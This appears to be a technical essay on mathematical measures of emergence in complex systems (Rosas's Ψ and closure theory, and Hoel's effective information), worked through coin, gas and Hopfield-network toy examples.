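Ψ is the information that the macro variable V has about its own future, minus the sum of the information that each part has about V's future. Δ is the same difference calculated for the future of a single part, using the part that gives the highest value. Γ is the most information that V has about the future of any one part. A positive Ψ is enough to show that V is emergent, and a positive Δ is enough to show downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V is causally decoupled.

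For the parity of the three coins, I(V; V′) is 1 bit and each coin contributes zero, so Ψ is 1 bit. Γ is also zero, which confirms the decoupling. If the machine mistakenly changed the parity with a probability of 0.1 each minute, the parity would predict its next value only as well as a single coin turned over with that probability, and Ψ would fall to 0.531 bits.

Each term in Ψ involves only two variables at a time, and adding a part adds just one term. Researchers can therefore calculate Ψ for systems with hundreds of parts, and they don't need to choose a redundancy rule. The proof that a positive score is sufficient, which Rosas and colleagues set out in an appendix to the preprint of their paper, has three steps:

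1. V contains no more information about V′ than the full state X does, so Ψ is at most I(X; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′).
2. That difference is at most Syn(X; V′), the synergy of the parts about V′. Subtracting everything the parts say separately removes all the non-synergistic information at least once.
3. V′ is calculated from X′, and a less detailed target should not have more synergy, so Syn(X; V′) is at most Syn(X; X′).

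Ψ therefore cannot exceed the emergence capacity. The second and third steps are properties that Rosas and colleagues require a decomposition to have, rather than theorems about every decomposition, and the third matters a good deal.

### When Ψ misses emergence

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, so a score of zero or below is inconclusive. One reason is that Ψ tests only whether V predicts its own next value. In the XOR system, let V be whether the two coins differ. V perfectly predicts the first coin's next state, so it is emergent. But the machine tosses the second coin afresh, so whether the coins will differ next time is random, and Ψ is zero. Δ does detect the emergence, with a value of 1 bit.

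The other reason is redundancy. Suppose ten coins all show the same face and never change during a run of the experiment. They show heads in half the runs and tails in the other half. Let V be the face they share. V carries 1 bit about its own future, but each of the ten coins carries that same bit, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

V rightly fails the test, because its value can be read off a single coin. Rosas and colleagues prove that such a variable is never emergent, and the emergence capacity of the ten coins is zero. Emergence by decomposition requires the parts to carry different information, so it does not measure unity in the sense of parts moving in lockstep. This may surprise someone looking for collective agents, who might see lockstep as a model case of many things acting as one.

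The size of the score is still misleading. The ten coins share one bit, and Ψ subtracts it ten times. In a system that also has some synergy, this repeated subtraction can hide the synergy. Suppose each of the three coins in the parity system has a lamp beside it, and the lamps are either all permanently on or all permanently off. A part is now a coin with its lamp, and V records both the parity and whether the lamps are on. V carries 2 bits about its own future. Each part reveals the state of the lamps, which is 1 bit, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though V includes the parity, which no part reveals. With the parity alone as V, the same system would score 1.

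This weakness worsens as a system grows, because the calculation subtracts the shared information again for each new part. It is especially serious for living things, where several parts often carry the same information, which protects the whole when some of them fail.

### Corrections for redundancy

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Ψ by adding back what it has subtracted too often. Information that all n parts share should be subtracted once, but Ψ subtracts it n times. The first correction therefore adds it back n − 1 times:

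Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) Red(all n parts; V′)

The correction adds 9 × 1 bit for the ten coins in lockstep, raising the score from −9 to 0. For the coins with lamps, it adds 2 × 1 bit, raising the score from −1 to 1 and revealing the synergy.

Some information may be common to most of the parts but not all. The second correction deals with information shared by groups of n − 1 parts. Let R be the sum of the redundancies of all n such groups. Each group's redundancy includes whatever all n parts share, so adding R puts that information back too many times, and the last term has to compensate:

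Ψ₂ = Ψ + (n − 2) R + [n − 1 − n(n − 2)] Red(all n parts; V′)

For the ten coins in lockstep, this gives −9 + 80 − 71, which is again zero. Further corrections continue down to pairs of parts. Sas and colleagues prove that a positive value of any corrected score is sufficient for emergence, and that the complete series gives the synergy itself. The second result holds only if V predicts its own future as well as the full state of the parts does, because Ψ starts from I(V; V′) rather than I(X; V′). Otherwise the final score is lower than the synergy.

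Researchers can stop the series after any correction. The first correction needs only one redundancy term, regardless of the number of parts, n, and the second needs n + 1. In practice, the first may account for most of the total correction. In recordings of schools of ten fish, it raised the average score from about zero to 0.98.

Unlike Ψ, the corrected scores depend on a redundancy rule. Sas and colleagues used Barrett's rule, which gives the largest redundancy possible without negative terms, so the first correction is also as large as possible. If the parts provide equal amounts of *different* information, Barrett's rule treats those amounts as shared, and the correction adds them back. A score that becomes positive only after correction is therefore weaker evidence than a positive Ψ, unless it stays positive under a different rule.

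### Coins that never interact

Even an uncorrected positive score can mislead, as the earlier example of two untouched coins in different towns shows. Across many such pairs, all four combinations of heads and tails are equally common. Let V be whether the coins match. If they match now, they will match later, so V carries 1 bit about its own future. Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether the two will match, so Ψ = 1. Γ is zero, so the match also counts as causally decoupled from the coins.

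This is the same result as for the parity of the three coins on the table, even though the machine coordinates every move there and nothing is coordinated here.

| System | Macro variable V | Ψ | Δ | Γ | Emergence capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coins, machine preserves parity | Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two coins, XOR machine | Whether they differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten coins in lockstep | Shared face | −9 | −9 | 1 | 0 |
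| Three coins with lamps | Parity and lamps | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two coins that never interact | Whether they match | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All values are in bits, and the last column uses Williams and Beer's minimum-information rule.

The theory applies to the untouched coins. They meet the three assumptions that Rosas and colleagues make: researchers observe every part, the next state depends only on the present one, and V supervenes on the parts. The paper also explicitly covers deterministic systems that start from random conditions, as these coins do.

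The problem also arises when the coins move. This answers the objection that frozen coins are a degenerate case, since a recording of a single pair would show no change and the probabilities make sense only across many pairs. If each coin has its own machine that turns it over with a probability of 0.1 each minute, independently of the other coin, the match changes only when exactly one machine acts, which has a probability of 0.18. The match then carries 0.320 bits about its own future, each coin still carries none, and Ψ is 0.320. Requiring emergence of a higher order doesn't solve the problem either. With a hundred untouched coins in a hundred towns, any 99 of them reveal nothing about the parity of the whole set, so that parity is emergent of order 99, the highest possible.

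The problem also arises with more ordinary variables than parity. Let V be the number of heads among ten untouched coins, a count like the number of ants outside a nest. V carries 2.71 bits about its own future, and each coin carries only 0.077 bits about that future, so Ψ is 1.94. Ten independent coins therefore score far higher than ten coins in lockstep. With Barrett's rule, the first correction for redundancy raises the score to 2.63.

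The choice of redundancy rule offers a solution, but an awkward one. The minimum-information rule gives the two untouched coins 1 bit of emergence capacity, which agrees with Ψ. So does a measure proposed by Rosas and colleagues, based on the most informative variable that is independent of each individual part. But under most of the measures that Liardi and colleagues compared, the capacity would be zero, so the match could not be emergent even though Ψ = 1.

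The conflict comes from the third step of the proof, which requires that a less detailed target never have more synergy than a more detailed one. When the target is whether the coins will match, as in the XOR case, there is 1 bit of synergy. When the target is the two future faces, which contain more detail, these measures give zero. Any measure that gives both answers violates the requirement. Rosas and colleagues are correct that Ψ works for every decomposition with the properties they list, but many of the field's measures lack those properties. Someone who prefers one of those measures cannot treat a positive Ψ as proof of emergence.

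### What a positive score means

The definition is right about the two coins, because someone who knows only that they match can predict that they will match tomorrow, while someone who knows only one face cannot. But this is not evidence that the coins are integrated. Ψ compares V with observers who each see one part and never confer. If one observer predicted the first coin and another predicted the second, they could pool their predictions and predict the match perfectly. A positive Ψ shows that V depends on several parts and that something about V lasts, but it does not establish even the weakest of the three claims about collectives, which is that the parts interact.

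Published explanations of the theory sometimes suggest otherwise. The review by Mediano and colleagues says that emergence occurs when groups of variables influence the future together "but not separately". But each untouched coin alone completely determines its own future. Riedl and Rosas describe a positive score as a sign of "dynamical synergy", which is accurate as long as readers don't take synergy to mean interaction.

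In their review, Mediano and colleagues reply to two related objections. One is that the results depend on how we divide the system into parts. We could describe the two coins by the face of the first coin and whether the coins match, which specifies their state just as completely. The match would then be a part, so it could not be emergent, while the face of the second coin would become a macro variable with Ψ = 1. Mediano and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength, because a theory of parts and wholes ought to give different answers for different parts. That is fair when the system has natural parts, as with ants or coins. But the untouched coins are already divided into their natural parts, and they still give Ψ = 1.

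The other objection is that prediction is not causation. Mediano and colleagues answer that the formulas need only a set of probabilities. The results describe prediction if those probabilities come from passive observation, but under some further conditions they describe causes if the probabilities come from experiments that set the parts by hand. But an experimenter who set the two coins by hand, using each combination equally often, would get the same probabilities as before and the same Ψ. The experiment would show that each coin affects whether the pair will match, but not that the coins affect each other.

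One better control is Φ, the older measure of integrated information. For two untouched coins it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and it is zero for any set of independent parts that do not interact. The corrected version, Φ_R, is also zero for the coins under Barrett's rule. If Ψ is positive but Φ_R is zero, we should suspect that the macro variable persists only because the separate parts do.

Another control uses surrogate data. Riedl and Rosas recommend testing claims of emergence against specific null hypotheses. The relevant one here is that each part behaves as before but independently of the others. To simulate this, we repeat the experiment many times and combine the first coin from one run with the second coin from another. For the untouched coins, Ψ stays at 1 in the mixed data, so the original score is not evidence of interaction. For the three coins whose parity the machine preserves, mixing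 the runs reduces Ψ from 1 to 0. Such a drop shows that the parts depend on each other or on a common influence. Here the common influence is the machine, since these coins do not act on each other either.

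## When does a higher level run by its own rules?

Ψ compares a macro variable with the parts taken separately, while the test for hierarchical emergence compares it with all the parts together. If tracking every ant doesn't predict the fraction of ants outside the nest any better than that fraction's own history does, we can study the rules the fraction follows without tracking the ants.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea from an analogy with computer programs. When a computer runs the line c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Many arrangements of electrons hold the same a and b, and someone who wants a different c can change a or b and ignore the electrons. Rosas and colleagues call a macro process "software-like" if it has this independence from its parts,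 whether or not anyone designed it. The independence is limited because the micro level's rules still determine which macro processes can run on it.

### Grouping pasts by what they predict

To make the analogy exact, Rosas and colleagues use computational mechanics, a field that the physicist Jim Crutchfield pioneered. Its basic step is to sort a system's possible histories by the forecasts they support. Two pasts belong together if they give the same probabilities for every future, however far ahead:

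p(future | past A) = p(future | past B), for every possible future

A set of pasts that belong together in this way is a causal state. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), which is the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive power.

In the earlier example, a machine turns a coin over with a probability of 0.1 each minute. Once the current face is known, earlier faces don't help predict later ones, so all the histories that end in heads form one causal state and all those that end in tails form another. If the machine instead tossed the coin every minute, no history would help predict the next face, and there would be only one causal state.

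Predicting what a system will do sometimes requires its past readings as well as its current one. Suppose a lamp alternates between two minutes on and two minutes off. If it is on now, you can tell whether it will be on a minute from now only if you also know whether it was on a minute ago. The lamp has four causal states, one for each combination of its last two readings.

In Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*, Rosas compares an ε-machine to an elevator, where the effect of pressing a button depends on the current floor, the direction of travel and the buttons pressed earlier. Likewise, an ε-machine's current causal state and the next observation together determine its next causal state. We can therefore read the machine either as a hidden mechanism that generates the observations or as an automaton that takes them as input. The second reading is why Rosas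 and colleagues speak of computation. Computation in this sense requires very little, since even a coin that usually stays as it is counts as computing something.

### Two machines for one macro variable

As before, X is the full state of the parts and V is a macro variable. V's ε-machine is built from V's own past. Rosas and colleagues add another machine, the υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying"), which groups the pasts of the *parts* only by what they predict about V's future.

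The two machines can differ a great deal. In the transfer system, the second coin takes the face of the first, and then the first is tossed again. Let V be the face of the second coin. The history of V looks like a series of fair tosses, so its ε-machine has a single state. But anyone who can see the first coin knows the next value of V, so the υ-machine has two states.

Comparing the machines leads to three definitions of a self-contained level.

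- *Informational closure* means that the parts add nothing to the prediction of V: I(past of X; future of V) = I(past of V; future of V), for futures of any length.
- *Causal closure* means that V's ε-machine and υ-machine coincide, so that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Every difference among the parts that matters to V's future is then visible in V's own past.
- *Computational closure* means that V's ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X. Anyone who knows the causal state of the parts can work out the causal state of V.

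When the left side of the equation for informational closure is larger than the right, the difference is the number of bits of information the lower level provides about V's future beyond what V itself provides.

If we think of an ε-machine as the theory of a process, then a level is computationally closed when we can get its theory by simplifying the theory of the parts, without starting again from macro-level data.

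### A gas of two molecules

The Ehrenfest model, physicists' standard toy model of diffusion, shows how this works. A container with two connected chambers holds some molecules. At each step we choose one molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. Rosas and colleagues treat any number of molecules, but with two molecules and q = 1/2 we can do the calculations by hand.

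A molecule is in state 1 if it is in the left chamber and 0 if it is in the right, so the two-molecule gas has four states (00, 01, 10 and 11). At each step, the gas stays the same with probability 1/2, or exactly one molecule changes chamber, with probability 1/4 for each molecule. V is the number of molecules on the left.

| State now | Count now | Next count is 0 | Next count is 1 | Next count is 2 |
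|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rows for 01 and 10 are the same, so once we know that one molecule is on the left, which one it is makes no difference to the future count. The υ-machine therefore merges 01 and 10, leaving three states, which are the three values of the count. The count is closed in all three senses.

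We can also calculate the count's share of the information the gas carries from one step to the next. Over a long run the four states are equally common, so the entropy of the full state is 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the next, so the gas as a whole carries 0.5 bits. The count has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and knowing the present count leaves 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the next, so the count carries 0.25 bits. The other 0.25 bits concern which molecule is where and don't help predict the next count.

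The same four states could also be grouped by a warning light that is on when both molecules are in the left chamber and off otherwise, so that 00, 01 and 10 all look alike. When the light is off, its chance of coming on at the next step depends on which of those three states the molecules are in. The chance is 1/4 from 01 or 10, but zero from 00, because both molecules would have to move and only one moves at a time.

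The history of the light only partly makes up for this. If the light has just gone off, exactly one molecule must have left, so the chance that it comes back on is 1/4. If it stays off for another step, the chance falls to 1/6, then to 0.15, and keeps falling towards about 0.146 without reaching it. The forecast changes slightly with each step the light stays off, so the light's ε-machine needs infinitely many states, although the whole gas needs only four. The positions of the molecules provide 0.156 bits about whether the light will be on at the next step, while the light's entire history provides only 0.079, so about half the available information is missing from that history.

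The light's υ-machine has three states, which correspond to two, one or no molecules on the left, so working out what the light depends on recovers this count.

The amount of information that closure makes unnecessary grows with the system. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) works through the same model and gives an entropy of N bits for the full state of N molecules, but roughly ½ log₂(πeN/2) bits for the count. For 100 molecules, that is 100 bits for the full state and about 4.4 for the count, and the other 95.6 or so bits aren't needed to predict the count.

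### What the theorems prove

Rosas and colleagues prove three theorems about how the closures are related. The results depend on the type of coarse-graining. A spatial coarse-graining, such as a count of molecules, uses only the present state of the parts. A spatio-temporal one, such as a running average, may also use their history.

Theorem 1, which holds for both types, states that V is causally closed if and only if it is informationally closed. Causal closure looks stronger, because it requires the two machines to have the same structure, whereas informational closure only requires two amounts of information to be equal. The proof relies on each machine being as small as possible. If V's own past predicts V as well as the micro past does, then V's ε-machine contains every distinction in the υ-machine. It contains no others, because it includes only distinctions that improve the forecast.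 The states of the two machines therefore match one to one.

The theorem is a less remarkable result about causes than its name suggests. Both closures are defined by conditional probabilities, so the proof doesn't have to connect prediction to intervention. That connection comes from assuming that X records everything that matters and that the same probabilities hold when an experimenter sets the state by hand. Under that assumption, causal closure guarantees control. For example, an experimenter can steer the number of molecules on the left by setting the count and leaving to chance which molecules go where. If something important is missing from the data, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose we record a barometer in fine detail and find that whether it points to "high" is a closed level. Turning the needle by hand today still won't change tomorrow's reading, because the needle is driven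 by air pressure, which we did not record.

By Theorem 2, which holds only for spatial coarse-grainings, a causally closed coarse-graining is also computationally closed. The converse is false, as the transfer system shows. The second coin's ε-machine has one state, and a single state is a coarse-graining of anything, so the coin is computationally closed. But it is not causally closed, because its next face can be predicted exactly from the first coin and not at all from its own past, a difference of one full bit.

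To see why history has to be excluded, let X be a stream of random instructions to a machine. Eight times out of ten the instruction is to leave a coin alone, and otherwise it is equally likely to be "show heads" or "show tails". Let V be the face of the coin, which depends on the history of the instructions. The whole list of past instructions predicts the coin's future faces no better than its current face does, so V is causally closed. But the instructions are random and have only one causal state, while the coin has two, and we cannot coarse-grain one state into two. Rosas and colleagues offer a different counterexample, a copy of X that runs one step late. It doesn't work as they describe, because the present state of X determines what the copy will show next. The copy is therefore not closed unless X is fully predictable.

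Theorem 3 connects closure to lumpability, an older idea about Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. Grouping the states usually destroys this property. The warning light's future, for example, depends on how long it has been off. A chain is *strongly lumpable* under a grouping if the grouped process is still a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, however we start the system. It is *weakly lumpable* if the grouped process is a Markov chain for at least one way of starting it.

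Rosas and colleagues apply these notions to the causal states of the parts, which always form a Markov chain even if the parts themselves do not. Informationally closed spatial levels correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states, and computationally closed levels to weakly lumpable ones. The result for strong lumpability also requires that every causal state can eventually lead to every other and that the system does not run in a fixed cycle. The gas meets these conditions. The three coins whose parity never changes do not, because no odd arrangement leads to an even one. We can still check directly that their parity is closed.

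This link is useful because mathematicians have already written algorithms that search a Markov chain for lumpable groupings. It also shows that computational closure is the more fragile property. The second coin in the transfer system looks random only while the first coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If someone sets the first coin to heads, the second coin's next face is certain.

For spatial coarse-grainings, the theorems show that computational closure is the weakest of the three conditions and that informational closure guarantees it. Quanta Magazine instead presents computational closure as a further condition that completes the account, and describes computationally closed systems as strongly lumpable.

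Whether closure is what people mean by emergence remains unsettled. *Emergence (2025)*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, summarises the three closures and then questions how they relate to novelty, a common mark of emergence. The complex-systems researcher Chris Adami objects to the causal language. He told Quanta Magazine that he was uncomfortable with the idea that the macro scale can drive the micro scale, since the macro scale is only a set of variables that somebody has invented. The two-molecule gas example partly addresses his objection, because we can invent any grouping we like but cannot make the warning light closed by choosing to. However, closure concerns what the count's future depends on. It does not require the count, which is itself made of molecules, to push them around.

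### A walker, a memory and a crowd

Several closed levels can be nested in the same system. Rosas and colleagues consider a walker moving over a network whose nodes are grouped into modules. Links within a module are strong, and links between modules are weak. At each step, the walker follows a link with probability proportional to its strength.

Suppose a network has two modules of 10 nodes and three of 20. Each link within a module has a weight of 20, and each link between modules has a weight of 1. A node in a small module has 9 links inside the module, with a total weight of 180, and 70 links outside it, with a total weight of 70. When the walker moves from that node, it stays in the module with probability 180/250, or 0.72. It goes to the other small module with probability 0.04 and to each large one with probability 0.08. These probabilities are the same for all ten nodes in the module.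 The module is therefore a closed level, meaning that once we know which module the walker is in, knowing the exact node doesn't help predict which module comes next.

A coarser macro variable that records only whether the walker is in a small or a large module is also closed. From either small module, a move leads to a large one with probability 0.24. The system therefore has at least three levels: module size, module identity and node.

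The argument for closure depends on the nodes of a module being interchangeable, not on the module being tightly knit. It works for any two weights, even if links between modules are stronger than links within them. If we raise the weight of one node's link to a large module from 1 to 51, a walker at that node stays in its module with probability 0.6 instead of 0.72, and the module level is no longer exactly closed. Real neighbourhoods, where one street leads to the bridge and the others do not, would also not be exactly closed, because their streets are not interchangeable.

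The case closest to a mind is the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might retrieve memories. Each of n neurons is on (+1) or off (−1). To store a set of patterns, where pₖᵢ is the value of pattern k at neuron i, we give the link between neurons i and j the weight

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ pₖᵢ pₖⱼ

Two neurons that agree in most of the patterns will then tend to switch each other on. At each step, neuron j adds up its inputs, hⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Xᵢ, and the larger the sum, the more likely it is to be on at the next step. If we start the network near one of the stored patterns, it usually completes the pattern.

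Now let Vₖ measure how closely the network currently matches pattern k:

Vₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ pₖᵢ Xᵢ

Vₖ is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and near 0 for no resemblance. Substituting the weights into the input of neuron j gives

hⱼ = Σₖ pₖⱼ Vₖ

The individual neurons affect the right side only through the match scores. Each neuron's next state depends only on those scores, so the scores are closed. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the network retrieves memories at the level of patterns, and that it makes no difference which neurons produce a given set of scores.

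The result is exact because the formula also gives each neuron a link to itself. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) sets those links to zero, as is usual. Each neuron's input then contains a small extra term that depends on its own present state. For 24 patterns and 400 neurons, the size of this term is 24/400, or 0.06. The match scores therefore no longer fully determine what each neuron does, and closure is in general only a good approximation. The approximation improves as the network grows relative to the number of patterns.

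The parts of a closed level can also be simulated people, as in models of how refugees move between camps, where each person decides whether to leave and where to go. Under certain conditions, the numbers of people in each camp form a closed level, and researchers can simulate those numbers directly. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of camps, not the number of people. This closed level is a list of headcounts, which nobody would call an agent, even though its parts are models of agents.

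### The lattice of levels

The two-molecule gas is small enough to check every possible grouping of its four states. Of the 15 groupings, seven are closed and eight, including the warning light, are not.

| Closed level of the gas | Causal states | Bits carried from step to step |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 4 | 0.5 |
| Count on the left | 3 | 0.25 |
| Whether the molecules are together and, if not, which is on the left | 3 | 0.25 |
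| Position of molecule 1 | 2 | 0.189 |
| Position of molecule 2 | 2 | 0.189 |
| Whether the molecules are together | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing (all four states merged) | 1 | 0 |

We can order these levels by detail, from the full state to the level that records nothing. For instance, the count is finer than whether the molecules are together, but neither finer nor coarser than the position of molecule 1. Mathematicians call such an ordering a lattice if any two members have a nearest common member above them and another below.

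One problem with the test for informational closure is that pure noise always passes it. In the sixth row, the molecules switch between together and apart with probability 1/2 at each step, so whether they are together is a fair coin toss each time. This property is closed only because nothing could help to predict it. Earlier work on "dynamical independence" has the same problem because it relies on informational closure alone.

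For this reason Rosas and colleagues propose drawing the lattice over ε-machines instead of groupings. The machine for a noisy level has one state, just like the machine for a level that records nothing, so the lattice treats the two levels as the same. If a system consists of two perfect copies of a process, each copy is closed, but both have the same machine and count as one computation. The seven closed levels of the gas have six distinct machines between them. This simplification matters more in larger systems, because the number of groupings grows very fast, and ten states can already be grouped in 115,975 ways.

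The ε-machines also distinguish conserved quantities that store information from those that don't. Rosas and colleagues compare two cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. Under rule 150, each cell takes the parity of itself and its two neighbours, and the parity of the whole row never changes. It can be odd or even depending on how the row started, so it stores 1 bit, like the parity of the three coins. Under rule 60, each cell combines with only one neighbour. The parity of the row is also closed, but it is always even, so it stores no information.

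Combining two closed levels does not always give another closed level. Rosas and colleagues imply that it does when they say, without deriving it, that the closed levels form a sublattice of all the coarse-grainings. Suppose a machine turns over each of two coins with a probability of 0.1 every minute. It also tosses a third coin afresh each minute, which determines whether it uses one random draw for both turns or a separate draw for each. Each of the first two coins is closed, because its chance of turning is 0.1 whatever the other coins show. The pair is not closed, because the chance that both turn is 0.1 or 0.01 depending on the third coin, and we can't tell which from the pair's history. Two macro variables that each follow rules of their own therefore may not follow joint rules of their own.

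### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

The 2024 theory describes closed levels but doesn't explain why a system should have any. Rosas argues that one reason is symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of a system's states that leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. In the gas, swapping the two molecules is a symmetry because the rule treats them alike. Merging all the states that a symmetry can turn into one another always produces a closed level. Swapping the molecules merges 01 and 10, which gives the count.

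Most symmetric systems have several symmetries, and each self-contained set of them gives a closed level. Larger sets give coarser levels, so the levels form a hierarchy. The four states of the gas form the corners of a square, where neighbouring corners differ in the position of one molecule. The square's rotations and reflections generate all seven closed levels in the table. With more molecules, we also get intermediate levels by counting the molecules in separate blocks.

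Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks of 20 by 20 neurons. He stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection, which makes 24 patterns. Some of the resulting levels record only which letter the network resembles, regardless of its orientation. Others also record whether the letter is reflected. Over 250 time steps, the current state of these levels predicted their future state substantially better than was the case for random groupings of the same size. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the comparison measures how well a level predicts itself, whereas closure depends on how much knowing the states of the neurons would improve that prediction. Random groupings are also a weak baseline.

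Tracking only the count can take far less computation. Suppose we can observe the molecules only through noisy sensors and want to keep an up-to-date estimate of the gas. Rosas calculates that for 40 molecules, a supercomputer would take about fourteen days to update the estimate of the full state once. Updating the estimate of the count alone, using the total of the readings, would take a few millionths of a billionth of a second. However, the total of the noisy readings contains somewhat less information about the count than the separate readings do.

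Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. It explains closure better in gases than in organisms, whose parts, such as the heart and liver, are not interchangeable. Closed levels in systems with specialised parts would need another explanation.

### When closure is not exact

The theory assumes that a system is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time, which rules out an animal that is learning or a colony that is growing. It also assumes discrete states, although quantities in living systems such as temperature and voltage vary continuously. Rosas and colleagues expect that both assumptions can be relaxed but leave this to later work.

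A more immediate obstacle is estimating ε-machines from data. Rosas and colleagues know the system's rules in all their case studies, so they can establish closure by algebra, but an experimenter has only recordings. If we record whether each of 36 ants is inside or outside, a pair of successive observations can take about 5 × 10²¹ values, and no laboratory could observe more than a tiny fraction of them. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that applying the theory to data from large systems is not straightforward.

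Exact closure is also rare. Rosas and colleagues describe lumpability as the exception, and Rosas says in Quanta Magazine that living things may be only partly closed. Heart muscle cells vary widely in which genes they use and how much protein they contain, yet they beat together and the heart still pumps. But a change to a single letter of DNA can be catastrophic. Rosas wonders whether organisms are better off with such "leaky" emergence, because the large scale sometimes needs to respond to small details.

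Researchers can allow for leaks by using existing algorithms to find groupings that are nearly lumpable. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence (2026)* measures a closure error by comparing two ways of computing the next macro state. The first runs the parts forward and then coarse-grains the result, and the second coarse-grains first and then applies the macro rule. The paper also assigns separate errors to the step from parts to groups and the step from groups to the whole.

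If we allow for leaks, closure becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to choose how large a leak to tolerate. Measuring the leak in bits can also hide rare but important exceptions, because mutual information is an average over all cases. Suppose that one animal in a million carries a mutation that stops its heart. Knowing whether an animal has the mutation adds at most about 0.00002 bits to a prediction of whether its heart will keep beating. Under almost any tolerance, the heart would count as closed, even though a microscopic detail determines whether that one animal's heart stops.

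## Do rival accounts find the same higher levels?

We can forecast a closed level without tracking its parts, but closure does not establish that the level has causal power its parts lack, or that the parts hold together as one thing. Researchers have proposed other tests for causal power and unity, and these do not always identify the same levels.

A small system shows how the accounts differ. At each step, a machine checks two coins. If both show heads (HH), it leaves them alone. Otherwise it chooses one of the other three arrangements (TT, TH or HT) with probability 1/3 each, possibly the current one. Let V be whether both coins show heads. V never changes during a run, so once V is known, knowing the exact arrangement doesn't improve a forecast of V. V is therefore causally closed.

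### Effective information

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) compare levels by their effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records what happens next. Effective information is the mutual information between the settings and the results:

EI = H(results) − H(results | settings)

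Effective information is high when each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. If a coarse-grained description has more effective information than the full one, Hoel and colleagues call the gain "causal emergence".

Setting the two coins to each of their four arrangements equally often also produces each arrangement equally often, so the results have an entropy of 2 bits. Three of the four settings each lead to three equally likely results, which leaves an uncertainty of 1.585 bits. The fourth leaves no uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 1.189 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.189, or 0.811 bits.

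Now suppose the experimenter sets only V. Half the time she puts both coins on heads, and half the time she picks one of the other three arrangements at random. V always keeps the value she gave it, so the effective information is 1 bit, a gain of 0.189 bits. Most other groupings have less effective information. Grouping the arrangements by whether the coins match, for example, gives only 0.08 bits.

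Hoel's essay *Agent above, atom below* argues from such gains that agents, with their intentions and goals, can causally emerge from the physics beneath them. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he calls causal emergence a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". In an online discussion of the essay, he added that being self-producing and purposeful primes a system for causal emergence. Even if that is right, we cannot infer purpose from a gain, because the two coins show a gain and have no purposes.

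### Two experiments or one?

The gain depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting. In his blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson argues that the probability of each macro state should be the sum of the probabilities of its micro states. If all four arrangements are equally likely, V should be "both heads" a quarter of the time, not half. V then carries 0.811 bits about its own future, the same amount as the full system carries about its own future, so the gain disappears.

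We can also match the weights the other way, by having the experimenter use HH half the time and each of the other arrangements a sixth of the time. The full system then carries 1 bit, and again there is no gain. In any system, a macro variable can't carry more information about the future than the full state does when the weights match, so a gain in effective information always comes from comparing two experiments with different weights.

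The size of the gain also depends on how many states a group contains. If there were 99 wandering states instead of three, V would behave just as before and still have 1 bit of effective information, but the full system would have 0.08 bits.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) questions how far the measure is causal or emergent. He describes Hoel's idea as being that an intervention characterised at the macro level can be more informative than one characterised at the micro level. This is true of the coins only in a limited sense, because nobody can set V without setting the coins. Every experiment on V is therefore also an experiment on the coins, with particular weights.

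Hoel's (2025) revision of the theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, lists Aaronson, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee among the critics of even weights. One of his several replies is that causation should not depend on how often states occur. For example, in a ring of components that each copy the one before, every component fully determines the next. But if the ring always starts in the same state, the mutual information between its present and its future is zero. An experimenter who tries all the states will find the copying mechanism, which passive observation may miss.

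Hoel also defends using separate weights at each level. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, we try it on and off, without weighting the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. This is a good reason to use even weights when studying a switch, but a weaker reason to subtract one experiment's result from another's and attribute the difference to the switch.

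A further reply is that the gains do not depend on this one measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) compared a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found that all of them showed gains at the macro level under many conditions. Effective information was the most conservative. However, the paper traces the agreement to a few ingredients that most of the measures share, so the results are not independent confirmations.

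### The 2025 revision

The revised theory starts from two of those ingredients. For a level with n states,

determinism = 1 − H(results | settings) / log₂ n

specificity = H(results) / log₂ n

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 if each state's effect is certain, and specificity is 1 if the effects are spread evenly over all the states. The score is the effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, so it measures the fraction of the maximum effective information that a level reaches. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) applies the same score to a system of six states. Grouping the states into appropriate pairs raises both determinism and specificity, while a poor grouping scores only 0.13.

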